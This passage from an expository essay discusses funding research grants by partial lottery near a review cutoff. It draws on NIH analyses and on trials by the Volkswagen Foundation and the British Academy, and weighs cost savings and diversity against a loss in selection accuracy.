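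The reviewer is most likely to make the wrong decision about projects near the cutoff, where mistakes usually lose little money, at least when projects have similar costs and payoffs. If 20% is the break-even cutoff, a successful project returns five times its cost. Funding the 15% project loses a quarter of its cost on average, and rejecting the 25% project gives up an average gain of the same size. Rejecting a project with an 80% chance of success would give up an average gain of three times its cost, but even if the reviewer underestimated its chance by a factor of two, her estimate would be 40% and she would still fund it.

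### Drawing lots near the line

If reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near a cutoff, and it matters little which of those they choose, a funder can save them effort by drawing lots. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications, and that NIH then choose among these at random or according to its priorities. NIH's current approach resembles the second option, though NIH gives other reasons for it.

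A few funders have tried awarding some grants by lottery. In autumn 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, received 594 applications to a programme for unusual ideas and shortlisted 119. An eight-member jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into a draw. The foundation argues that drawing lots spares reviewers from having to find differences among many equally high-ranking proposals. Knoke, writing for the foundation, reports that the researchers who monitored the experiment found a more diverse group of grantees.

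The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run a larger trial since 2022. Its fellows check whether each application for a small research grant meets a quality threshold. About 60% do, and a lottery chooses among them. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If the usual 60% passed, each application in the draw had about a one-in-three chance.

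The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports the interim results. Applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 to over 1,100 a round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change in awards seems to come from who applied. The lottery may have encouraged them to apply, but the draw itself didn't give them a much better chance than other applicants. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see how the research turned out.

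Some funders hold the lottery before reviewing anything. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that this costs 68% less than ordinary single-stage review, and reports 10% more submissions and 23% more funded projects from women than under the previous procedure. The saving comes from not reviewing most applications. If a funder draws 30 applications out of 100 and then funds the best 10, it has 70 fewer to review, but an outstanding application has a 70% chance of never being read. A lottery held after a first review puts fewer of the best applications at risk of rejection by chance.

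None of these results shows that lotteries select better research. If ranking took no time or money and the scores contained any information, funding the highest-scoring applications would do better on average than a random draw. Fang and colleagues calculate that if NIH could fund only half of the applications in their range, choosing by score would fund 58% of the half that was later cited more, compared with 50% in a lottery. Among 100 applications, that is 29 of the 50 most cited instead of 25. A lottery has to make up for those four by saving reviewers' time, reducing bias, or funding a wider variety of projects. Variety helps most when reviewers share a mistaken assumption, because a strict ranking would then reject every project that doesn't depend on it.

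The evidence from NIH fits a compromise like the Volkswagen Foundation's, which funds the few outstanding proposals outright and draws lots among the good ones. Something similar would work for a 20% cutoff on generalizability. If estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of two, any project estimated above 40% is above the cutoff, and any project estimated below 10% is below it. Only the projects in between need a draw or a closer look. A funder should probably use a narrower range for the draw, since a project estimated at 35% is much more likely to be above the cutoff than one estimated at 12%, and giving them equal chances would ignore that difference.

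Finding out whether a lottery or a sharp cutoff leads to better research would take a very large trial, because results vary so much between grants. If citations varied as widely as they did among the NIH grants, a trial would need about 6,000 grants chosen by each method to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in average citations. At 244 awards a round, the British Academy would need about fifty rounds to fund both groups.
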